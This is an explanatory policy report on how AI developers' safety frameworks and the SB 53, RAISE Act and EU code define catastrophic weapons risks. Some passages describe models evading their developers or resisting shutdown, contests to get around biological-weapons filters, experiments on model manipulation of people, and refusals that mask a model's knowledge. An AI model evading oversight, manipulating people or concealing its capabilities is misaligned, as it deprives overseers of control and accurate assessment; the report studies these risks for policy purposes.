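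Anthropic has released four updates since version 3.0, and none of them added a weapon type. The May 2026 update revised the biological and chemical weapons threshold for well-resourced teams without changing which weapons Anthropic considers. It lowered the amount of harm required but described the model's ability more narrowly. A model now crosses the threshold if it would let such a team design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

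Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation, so it doesn't list the removal of the two weapon types. The policy does give a general reason for a short list: Anthropic wants the document to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and handles legal requirements that go further in separate documents. In a footnote, Anthropic says that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning in the policy, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, rather than the meaning in "any specific statutory definition". It gives SB 53 as an example of a law whose definition it addresses elsewhere.

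SB 53 may still have had an indirect effect. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, both the framework and the voluntary policy then in force covered all four CBRN types. In February, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy only. The compliance framework may have made this easier, since it was a published document that still covered these weapons. Anthropic may also have decided, as OpenAI had in 2025, that knowledge from a model matters less for them. The removal does not fit the claim that companies cut their lists down to what the law names, because the law names both types.

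Version 3.0 also has a threshold that comes closer than anything else in Anthropic's voluntary policy to covering conventional weapons. It concerns AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, "weapons development" and AI itself. The policy does not limit "weapons development" to CBRN, so the phrase could include missiles, munitions and autonomous drones.

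Anthropic says its evaluations will for now cover only AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which could speed up all the other threats. The criteria for crossing the threshold also concern only AI research, so a model wouldn't cross it by being able to design a better missile. The threshold is about large research programmes, so it has little to do with someone asking how to build a bomb. Anthropic still added the threshold, at least on paper, after SB 53 was in force.

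The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, with its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. The weapons sections of its first risk report, from February 2026, cover chemical and biological weapons. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three main threat models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

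Anthropic's work on safeguards has the same focus. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, of becoming better at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters than the outside participants it pays to do so. The company said it met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of paid contests that tested its biological weapons filters between April and September.

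### OpenAI's policy since SB 53

OpenAI still uses the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and doesn't appear to have released a third version. When it published its compliance framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework still sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and treats nuclear and radiological weapons as research categories.

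OpenAI also carried the thresholds from its voluntary policy into its legal compliance framework. The "high" rating for biological and chemical weapons in the 2025 policy became tier 2, and the "critical" rating became tier 3. OpenAI had written the substance of these thresholds more than a year before it published them for SB 53.

OpenAI's compliance framework lowered the amount of harm that meets its definition of serious risk, replacing "thousands of people" with more than 50 deaths. The figure comes from SB 53, which also counts serious injuries. The change removed one of the reasons that would have excluded the railway station bombing in 2025, but OpenAI kept its weapons thresholds as they were and didn't add a category for explosives. It may have considered bomb-making advice too easy to find elsewhere to meet its 2025 criterion that a risk must be new.

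### What the order of events settles

In 2023, before SB 53 or SB 1047 existed, Anthropic and OpenAI had policies that covered CBRN weapons but left out conventional weapons. The ten other developers with policies had also left out conventional weapons before Newsom signed SB 53, so the legal definition did not cause developers to limit their original lists to CBRN weapons.

The changes since then don't fit it either. OpenAI shortened its list before the law and Anthropic shortened its list afterwards, and both ended up with fewer items than the legal list. Meta's July 2025 policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the company added its drone scenario in April 2026, when SB 53 was in force. No developer is known to have removed a conventional weapon from a policy that predates the law.

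Timing can't show what developers would have added without the law. OpenAI expected in 2023 that its list would probably need to grow, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, a short time to see whether penalties are discouraging additions. Timing also doesn't show where the companies or the lawmakers got their lists.

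## Where the laws' list of weapons came from

Anthropic and OpenAI had both named CBRN weapons in their safety policies before SB 1047, California's first bill on catastrophic harm from AI, became public. Lawmakers could have copied the list from the companies. The drafts of SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53 don't show whether lawmakers did, but the drafts do show that they considered wider wording than the companies used.

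SB 1047 covered "other grave harms" as serious as the ones it listed, which could have included a bombing. Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act covered many kinds of crime by unsupervised models. Neither provision is in the laws today. No sponsor, committee or governor appears to have explained in public why the list has only four types of weapon.

### SB 1047 and its "other grave harms"

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 was much stricter and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it the next month.

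The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed four kinds of critical harm:

1. the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
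3. the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it, including aiding and abetting a crime
4. "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The fourth clause did not depend on the type of weapon. If a bomber used a model's advice to kill 60 people in a railway station, a lawyer could have argued that this was as grave as a nerve agent attack with the same death toll. The bill's definitions set no number of deaths for "mass casualties", so a developer could not have been sure that 60 deaths were too few. The lawyer could also have made a weaker argument under the third clause, that the model had aided and abetted the bomber.

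SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Much bomb-making advice would have fallen under that exclusion, so whether the bill covered harm from a bomb would have depended on what the model added. But SB 1047 also required developers to have a testing procedure for critical harm, so they would have had to decide whether to include explosives in it, a decision SB 53 does not require.

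The fourth clause was in the bill from early on. In spring 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed "other comparably severe threats" among the bill's hazardous capabilities. Some readers thought the wording was dangerously loose. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Guide to SB 1047*, one argued that a court could easily interpret the phrase about other grave harms broadly, while another was confident that judges would follow the text.

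SB 1047's findings come closest to explaining why lawmakers chose these weapons. The findings warned that AI could help people create "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", as well as weapons for cyberattacks. This wording suggests the drafters started from an existing category of weapon rather than a study of what models could do. The findings don't mention radiological weapons, although the definition does.

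Newsom's known objections were about other things. He wrote that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and that covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### New York borrows the crimes clause but not the catch-all

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed on June 12, 2025, borrowed heavily from California's vetoed SB 1047. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), uses the same term, "critical harm", and the same phrase, "creation or use", for CBRN weapons. Its clause on crimes by models resembles SB 1047's, but the model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", whereas SB 1047 required only that human oversight be limited.

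The drafters left out the clause on other grave harms and raised the threshold to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The railway station bombing would not have met that threshold even if the bill had covered explosives.

The crimes clause was still broad, covering any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including aiding and abetting one. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarised the bill as covering a model that "could help a person commit a foreseeable crime". That description would include most cases of a model helping a bomber, but the bill's text is narrower because the model also had to act without meaningful human intervention.

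IAPP also quoted a supporter of the bill who said, "We're holding them to even less than what they promised". This is consistent with the bill mirroring developers' own commitments, though the speaker was describing how much the bill demanded, not which weapons it named. A New York State Senate press release gave help with bioweapons and automated crime as examples of the risks the sponsors had in mind.

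### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

As of July 8, 2025, SB 53 had no clause on other grave harms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing that month, describes a draft in which a catastrophic risk had to involve a "dangerous capability", a term the bill defined separately. The list of capabilities already included expert-level assistance with CBRN weapons, in nearly the same words as the final law.

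The Assembly amended the bill on July 17, September 2 and September 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By September 5, lawmakers had merged the two definitions into one. The merger did not change the weapons list, but other changes affected how the bill covered attacks with conventional weapons.

| Version | Minimum harm | Help with weapons | Crimes by a model | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
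| SB 1047, August 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for cyberattacks and crimes | CBRN | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | CBRN | The same crimes, with no meaningful human intervention | None |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident, scheme or course of conduct | CBRN | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | None |
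| SB 53 as signed, and the RAISE Act since March 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | CBRN | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight | None |

The change to the list of crimes matters most for property damage. Suppose an AI agent running without supervision sends drones carrying incendiary devices to an oil refinery. They cause $1.5 billion in damage and hurt nobody. Arson is a serious felony in California, so the July draft of SB 53 would have covered the attack. So would SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. The final definition covers it only if the agent had evaded someone's control, because arson isn't among its four crimes.

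Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" also narrowed the definition. An unsupervised agent that killed ten people in each of twelve drone attacks, for a total of 120, would have exceeded the July threshold of 100. Under the final wording, the developer could argue that none of the attacks counts, because no single one killed more than 50 people. This change affects conventional weapons more because they usually kill fewer people at a time than a pandemic or a nuclear explosion would.

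One amendment widened the bill's coverage by lowering the number of victims required. An unsupervised drone attack that killed 60 people and injured nobody else would have been too small for the July draft, but it can count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The amendments therefore did not simply remove conventional weapons from the bill, although they did cut the kinds of crime it covered.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), their analysis for the September 11 hearing, that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". They listed the merged definition and the new exclusion for publicly available information among the changes, but did not connect any change to a particular opponent.

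The main industry letter doesn't mention the weapons list either. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for Assembly members before they voted, quotes at length from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The groups objected to thresholds based on a developer's size, reporting deadlines, penalties, whistleblower rules and the risk of exposing trade secrets. They wrote after the September amendments, so earlier letters may have raised objections that lawmakers had already addressed.

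### New York adopts California's wording

Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amending bill followed on January 6, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

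The amendment replaced New York's broad crimes clause with California's four crimes before the clause ever applied. Hochul's stated concern was a general one about specificity. New York may have dropped the wording that covered arson and reckless killing only to match California.

Some of the comparisons available to lawmakers and companies at the time would not have alerted them to the loss. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* concluded that California's law defined risk "more broadly" than New York's first version. That was right about loss of control, which the New York bill did not list as a kind of critical harm. But her table described California's clause as covering conduct that would "constitute a crime", without mentioning that it was limited to four crimes. New York's list of crimes was broader for attacks with conventional weapons by an unsupervised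 model.

### The expert report and the sponsors' explanations

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended a policy of "trust, but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill.

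*What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the report's main statement about weapons. The experts wrote that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks for novices had grown since their March 2025 draft, and that frontier companies' own reporting showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

This is direct evidence that the companies' work influenced the case for the law, though only by showing danger. The experts can't have been the original source of the weapons list, because SB 1047 had named the same four types a year earlier. But relying on company reports favours the risks that companies already measure. A developer that tests its models for help with pathogens will eventually publish a worrying result, but if nobody tests for help with explosives, an expert group or legislature will have no such results to consider.

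The report also influenced the duty that matters most for weapons, which is to disclose capability thresholds. The committee's staff said in July that their amendments requiring this disclosure came from the working group's recommendations. The amendments didn't name any weapons that the thresholds had to cover.

Wiener's office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), committee staff wrote that the risk assessments required by that earlier bill broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

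Those statements are good evidence that lawmakers copied the practice of writing and publishing safety protocols. They are much weaker evidence about where the list of weapons came from, which neither mentions. The 2024 analysis names guidelines as a second model for the bill.

One possible common source is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its definition of potentially dangerous general-purpose models covered help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control, all of which are in SB 53. Most state bills also used the order's computing threshold as their reference point. Anthropic published its policy a month before the order, so Anthropic's list can't have come from it, though California's could have.

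The laws' wording doesn't show that the list came from a company. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" differs from the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's early policies, which describe what people with basic training could do with a model's help. The clearest borrowing is New York's, first from California's SB 1047 and then from SB 53. OpenAI later took the list of crimes in its 2026 compliance framework from the lawmakers.

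### What developers asked lawmakers for

Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law listed only CBRN weapons. SB 1047 already had the same list, so the proposal can't have been its source, but it would have given lawmakers no reason to add to it. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted practices similar to its own.

Anthropic's letter also contains an argument against anchoring. Anthropic warned that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could have a growing incentive to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". If that is right, SB 53 helps keep existing commitments in place, but the argument has little bearing on new ones. A company under competitive pressure might be even less willing to add a weapon to its framework that neither the law nor its rivals cover.

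By June 2026, Anthropic wanted a stronger law with a shorter list of weapons. In its proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments require independent evaluation of the most capable models and consider ways to block dangerous releases. Developers would have to test for four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three

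The proposal leaves out chemical weapons, which Anthropic's voluntary policy covered at the time. It also covers automated research more narrowly than that policy, which mentions "weapons development" in general. A model that could speed up missile design would fall under the proposal only if that ability also made biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control more likely.

Anthropic also recommended, in a footnote, that the new law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, so the definition would name four weapon types while the testing duties covered one. Anthropic said it had chosen risks whose harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI soon, and that the set might need adjusting. In an accompanying summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it argued that the state laws it had supported were no longer sufficient because they required only transparency.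 It wanted the government to have more power over models but did not ask for the law to cover more kinds of weapon.

Anthropic's shorter list is some evidence against the theory that the law's list narrows what companies consider. The company could have proposed any list without penalty, but it chose fewer weapons than SB 53 includes.

OpenAI's 2025 letter to California was about which rules would apply, not which weapons they should name. OpenAI offered to follow the European code instead, which covers more kinds of risk than SB 53, so it was not asking for the shortest possible list. It probably wanted to avoid having to follow two sets of rules. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is not reported to change the weapons the state laws name.

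Google and Meta don't appear to have taken public positions on the weapons list. Both belong to CCIA, one of the groups behind the joint letter on SB 53, and the published passages of that letter contain no request to change the list. Trade associations rarely speak for every member on every point, so the letter is only a rough guide to what the two companies wanted.

### The CSIS comparison

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine approaches to frontier AI in *Toward a Federal Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank: six state bills, the European code, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. Covering events up to June 2026, they found that the strictest state bills had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

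The finding supports mirroring, but mostly for procedures. Caroli and Mehta found that the nine approaches shared four duties: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. The approaches differed much more on which risks to cover. All the American bills included CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes by models with little human control, and most also included loss of control. The European code added large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

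They attribute the agreement to "coevolution" between governments and companies. The same few developers commented on each proposal, and the same researchers and advocacy groups worked on several of them. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, for example, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. On this account, the question of whether companies or lawmakers wrote the list first may be too simple, because a shared list could have come from people who had been talking to each other since 2023.

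CSIS also noted that the definition of catastrophe had narrowed since SB 1047, citing that bill's clause on other grave harms as an example of the earlier breadth. Caroli and Mehta suggest a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the benchmark and bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. If so, the identical weapons lists in different states reflect something closer to one decision than several independent ones. The lock-in could make it harder to add explosives later, because a state that did so would break the uniformity that companies and governors value.

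### Who wanted a broader law

Several people and groups wanted SB 53 or related legislation to go further, mostly by covering more companies and imposing more duties. The trade associations argued that small developers could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Caroli and Mehta recommended a way to bring individual smaller models under the law, and argued that only a binding law could guarantee that a company would withhold a dangerous model.

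People who wanted attention to more kinds of harm usually meant social harms. The committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047 began with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which warned of entrenched inequality, manipulation, misinformation and loss of control. The letter's passage on risks doesn't mention bombs or armed drones. No advocate in the debates over SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have asked for the laws to cover explosives, missiles or firearms by name, so lawmakers probably didn't consider and reject them.

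The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two months before the California Legislature finished SB 53. Caroli and Mehta describe one of the plan's aims as stopping the creation of unauthorised "CBRN weapons and explosives". California and New York both kept their lists to the four CBRN categories and left out explosives.

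## What happened when a European code named a risk that SB 53 does not

If developers cover only the risks that a law lists, their frameworks should differ under a different list. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists more risks than SB 53, and several companies write documents for both. The code includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a covert influence campaign, which SB 53's definition leaves out.

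OpenAI and Anthropic both include manipulation in their compliance frameworks, but neither has a threshold for it in its voluntary policy. Naming a risk in a legal text therefore seems to get it into a framework. The code also requires companies to look for risks beyond its list, and it mentions non-CBRN weapons as a possible source of such risks. No company that signed the code appears to have assessed conventional weapons as a result.

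### What the code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The code, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta rejected the code. Meta still has to comply with the act, but must show its compliance in another way.

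The full text of the safety chapter is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its drafters assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow it. It differs from SB 53 in several ways:

| | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the European code |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Help that makes CBRN attacks or accidents much easier or much worse, from design to use |
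| Cyberattacks | Attacks by an unsupervised model | Help with large, sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | A model evading its developer or user | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
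| Other risks | No duty to look for them | Duty to look for them |

A company that signs the chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

The company must also define measurable capability tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may use different criteria for any other risk it identifies if tiers are unsuitable, but not for these four. A signatory therefore can't meet the code's requirements on manipulation just by mentioning that risk.

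### OpenAI's entry without tiers

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 but dropped it from the tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the final European code came out. It hasn't restored persuasion to those categories, but in May 2026 it added manipulation to its compliance framework, which serves both SB 53 and the European code.

OpenAI took much of that document's list of risks from the two legal texts. Its definitions of cyber offence and CBRN follow the code almost word for word, so its CBRN category covers more kinds of help than SB 53 does. Its loss of control category starts with the code's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model and ends with SB 53's four crimes. The code's requirement is by far the most likely reason manipulation is on the list, since OpenAI's own policy had dropped the subject a year earlier.

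OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but says it is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and defines no tiers, reasoning that companies can best deal with many of these risks by monitoring how people use a model after release, not by testing it beforehand.

That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which usually involve many messages from many accounts. A company can see these in its usage data but not in a test of one conversation. But the argument doesn't explain how OpenAI meets the code's requirement for measurable tiers. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, so the fuller version that the code requires it to give the EU's AI Office could contain the tiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also accepts that signatories may need time to put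 the code fully into practice. But it gave the code's recent publication as the reason, and OpenAI's framework came out more than ten months later.

OpenAI may have borrowed its caveat from Google. In April 2026, Google called its assessment of manipulation "exploratory and subject to further research" and said it "may be substantially changed over time". Six weeks later, OpenAI used nearly the same words and applied them to "this risk tier", although the section has no tier.

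An entry this vague gives California almost nothing to enforce. The vagueness could reflect lawyers writing loosely about anything beyond the statute, but OpenAI's stated reason would explain it equally well. The loss of control tiers are also mostly exploratory, even though SB 53 does name that risk.

### Google's threshold and experiments

Google's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 on September 22, 2025, ten weeks after the code came out.

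The timing suggests that the code played a part, but Google DeepMind said the update as a whole drew on work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. It described the new threshold as building on earlier work and putting it into practice, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

The current version of Google's framework gives stronger evidence that Google was reading the code. Google promises an early review if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The code sets the same condition in nearly the same words. This shows that the code influenced the framework by April 2026, but not that Google added manipulation the previous September because of the code.

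A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way likely to add to expected harm at severe scale. Google labels the threshold exploratory, but it recommends the same level of security for the model's weights as for its main CBRN threshold, and it must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases such a model. It decided against stricter security because the harm would develop more slowly and society could build up defences.

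Google also tests for the ability. When it announced the threshold, it said it had developed a new set of evaluations that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study with three phases:

1. The researchers recruited participants and measured their attitudes on a subject.
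2. They assigned each participant at random to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups with an AI model, which had either explicit or non-explicit steering.
3. They measured attitudes again, along with what participants then did, and debriefed them.

The study measured how well a model changes people's minds (efficacy) and how readily it tries manipulative tactics (propensity). Google DeepMind linked this research to its threshold.

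The code requires the same of Google and OpenAI, but Google has set a threshold and run experiments, while OpenAI has only a heading and a promise of more research. If California added explosives to SB 53, the result might be similar. Every large developer would probably write a section on explosives, but only those that already knew how to test whether a model helps with bomb-making would have much to put in it.

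### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic signed the code, and by July 2026 its compliance framework covered harmful manipulation. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for that risk. In 2025 Anthropic considered including highly persuasive models in that policy but decided that the risk was not yet well enough understood.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers manipulation where a legal text requires it and has no threshold for it where it chooses its own list. This is some of the best evidence that legal lists affect frameworks, because both documents come from the same company and year. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had explained the difference. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has tiers for manipulation or only names it.

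Meta didn't sign the code and has no threshold for manipulation. This fits the pattern, but Meta's own criteria would make manipulation hard to include anyway. They require harm that people feel immediately or can't feasibly repair, and a campaign that changes opinions over several months might cause neither kind.

### METR's ready-made framework

Companies can also get a list of risks without reading the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework with placeholders, written as if by an imaginary developer. METR put it in the public domain, so any company can copy it.

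METR dated the latest version November 18, 2025, about seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. It based the text mainly on the European code and used SB 53 and its own comparison of company policies as secondary sources. A key shows which passages come from the code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53, and which come from neither. For example, METR cites SB 53 for the duty to describe how a framework incorporates standards and best practice.

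SB 53 did not change the list of risks in METR's example framework. In August, before the act was signed, METR (2025) already used the European code's four risks, which include harmful manipulation. An earlier METR example, based on the code's third draft, also had a section on manipulation. The November version still "always" selects the same four risks. A company that started from it would therefore have included manipulation in its framework for California, possibly without noticing that SB 53 doesn't require it.

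The code gives 14 examples of model capabilities that can be a source of risk. One is CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", and another is the ability to control physical systems. METR's shorter August list includes CBRN but omits other weapons and physical systems. METR was summarising and probably didn't mean to exclude them, but a company that worked only from the August example would not have seen either.

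The example also makes the listed risks easier to write about than any others. In August, METR suggested setting the threshold for cyber offence at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It reminded companies to define tiers for every risk they select, not just the main four, but a company that wanted to add explosives would have had to write that section without an example.

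No major developer appears to have said it copied the example, though OpenAI and Google refer to METR's work in their frameworks. METR doesn't claim that the example would reduce risks to an acceptable level, or that it would recommend this approach if the laws didn't exist. The example includes the four risks because the code requires them.

### Looking for other risks

The code's open-ended duty could cover conventional weapons. A company has to list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It then decides, based on the nature and sources of each risk, which ones are "systemic", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

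If a company applied this process to the railway station bombing, the deaths would clearly count as a harm to safety and public security. The phrase "other such weapon" could mean any weapon or only weapons comparable to CBRN. The code requires companies to resolve such doubts in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is, which favours including a bomb that can kill dozens of people.

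The company would then have to decide whether the risk is systemic, meaning that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that other businesses build on the model. Advice on making a simple bomb probably fails the first condition, because older models and printed manuals can provide it. Expert help with designing a guided missile is much more likely to meet that condition.

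Autonomous targeting fits the code's process better than bomb-making does. The code's sources of risk include a model's ability to operate autonomously, its ability to control physical systems, its access to them, and the amount of human oversight. An unsupervised model flying an armed drone would involve all four.

No major developer that signed the code is known to have added a conventional weapon to its framework. Meta, the only major developer known to name such a weapon, refused to sign.

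Companies may have considered explosives and decided that the risk was not systemic. They send the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, but much of this never becomes public. METR's August example included a promise to publish the risks a company had considered and its reasons for including or excluding them. If developers had adopted that promise, outsiders would know whether any of them had considered explosives.

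A company also has a reason to decide that a risk is not systemic, because once it identifies a systemic risk, it has to develop scenarios, run tests, estimate the harm and set criteria for accepting the risk. The code's duty to look for other risks therefore creates the same kind of incentive as SB 53's penalties, even though the code doesn't limit which weapons a company can consider.

### Manipulation as a substitute for explosives

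Under the anchoring hypothesis, companies cover the risks a law lists and leave out those it omits. The experience with manipulation supports the first claim but is evidence against the second. OpenAI included manipulation in the document that California can enforce, although SB 53 doesn't mention it and OpenAI could have written a separate document for Europe. But the entry has no tiers, so including it placed little burden on OpenAI.

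The code's open-ended duty to consider other weapons is also evidence against the second claim. If SB 53's short list were the main reason frameworks leave out explosives, that duty should have led companies to include them, and it doesn't seem to have. Companies may have their own reasons for leaving explosives out, such as the public availability of instructions, or they may do only what a legal text specifically requires. If they do only what is specifically required, legal lists would still be important, but this would be true of any list, not just California's.

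Manipulation is also an imperfect comparison for explosives. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as early as 2023, Anthropic had considered it, and Google was already researching it, so the code named a risk all three knew. No major developer is known to have had a threshold for explosives that a law could bring back. Models also became more capable between 2024 and 2026, which might have led some companies to cover manipulation without the code.

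A revision of the code could test this more directly. When the Commission published the code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, such as every two years. If a review moved "other such weapon" capabilities from the examples into the list of risks that companies must always assess, signatories would have to define tiers for them. Their California frameworks would then show whether they kept conventional weapons out of the document that SB 53 covers.

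## What system cards show developers tested

A framework describes the tests a developer intends to run, and a system card reports the results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards report two kinds of weapons test. Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and developers use them to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. Refusal tests measure whether the model declines harmful requests.

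Both companies' capability tests concern biological and chemical weapons, and most are about biology. Conventional weapons are more likely to come up in refusal tests, which at OpenAI include requests about violence. The companies were already testing this way in 2025, and neither appears to have added a weapon type to its capability tests since SB 53 took effect.

### A capability test of biological knowledge

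OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, developed a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A release in autumn 2026 shows how the test works and how a model's refusals can distort the result.

On October 30, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, which was then OpenAI's main model, and OpenAI added no training data. The difference is that Rosalind refuses fewer questions on subjects that could serve both science and harm. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the two models' results:

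| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Questions answered correctly | 63.3% | 78.3% |

OpenAI scored Rosalind by taking its most common answer from 32 attempts. Because the two models have the same weights, the 15-point gap in correct answers probably comes much more from Astra's refusals than from any lack of knowledge.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. This adjustment raised Rosalind's score from below 80 percent, the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "high" capability, to 85.0 percent. With the adjustment, the model passed the 80 percent level in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept its "high" rating for biological and chemical risks.

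The adjustment is cautious, since a model would probably get some of the refused questions wrong. But without it, a developer could make a model look less dangerous by training it to refuse, and anyone who got around the refusals would still have access to the model's knowledge. OpenAI also warns that these tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess whether a model could cause biological harm.

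Small differences in method can change the scores too. On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's result on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio had run, from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. The original run had allowed web searches, but the runs for the comparison models had not.

### A refusal test with requests about violence

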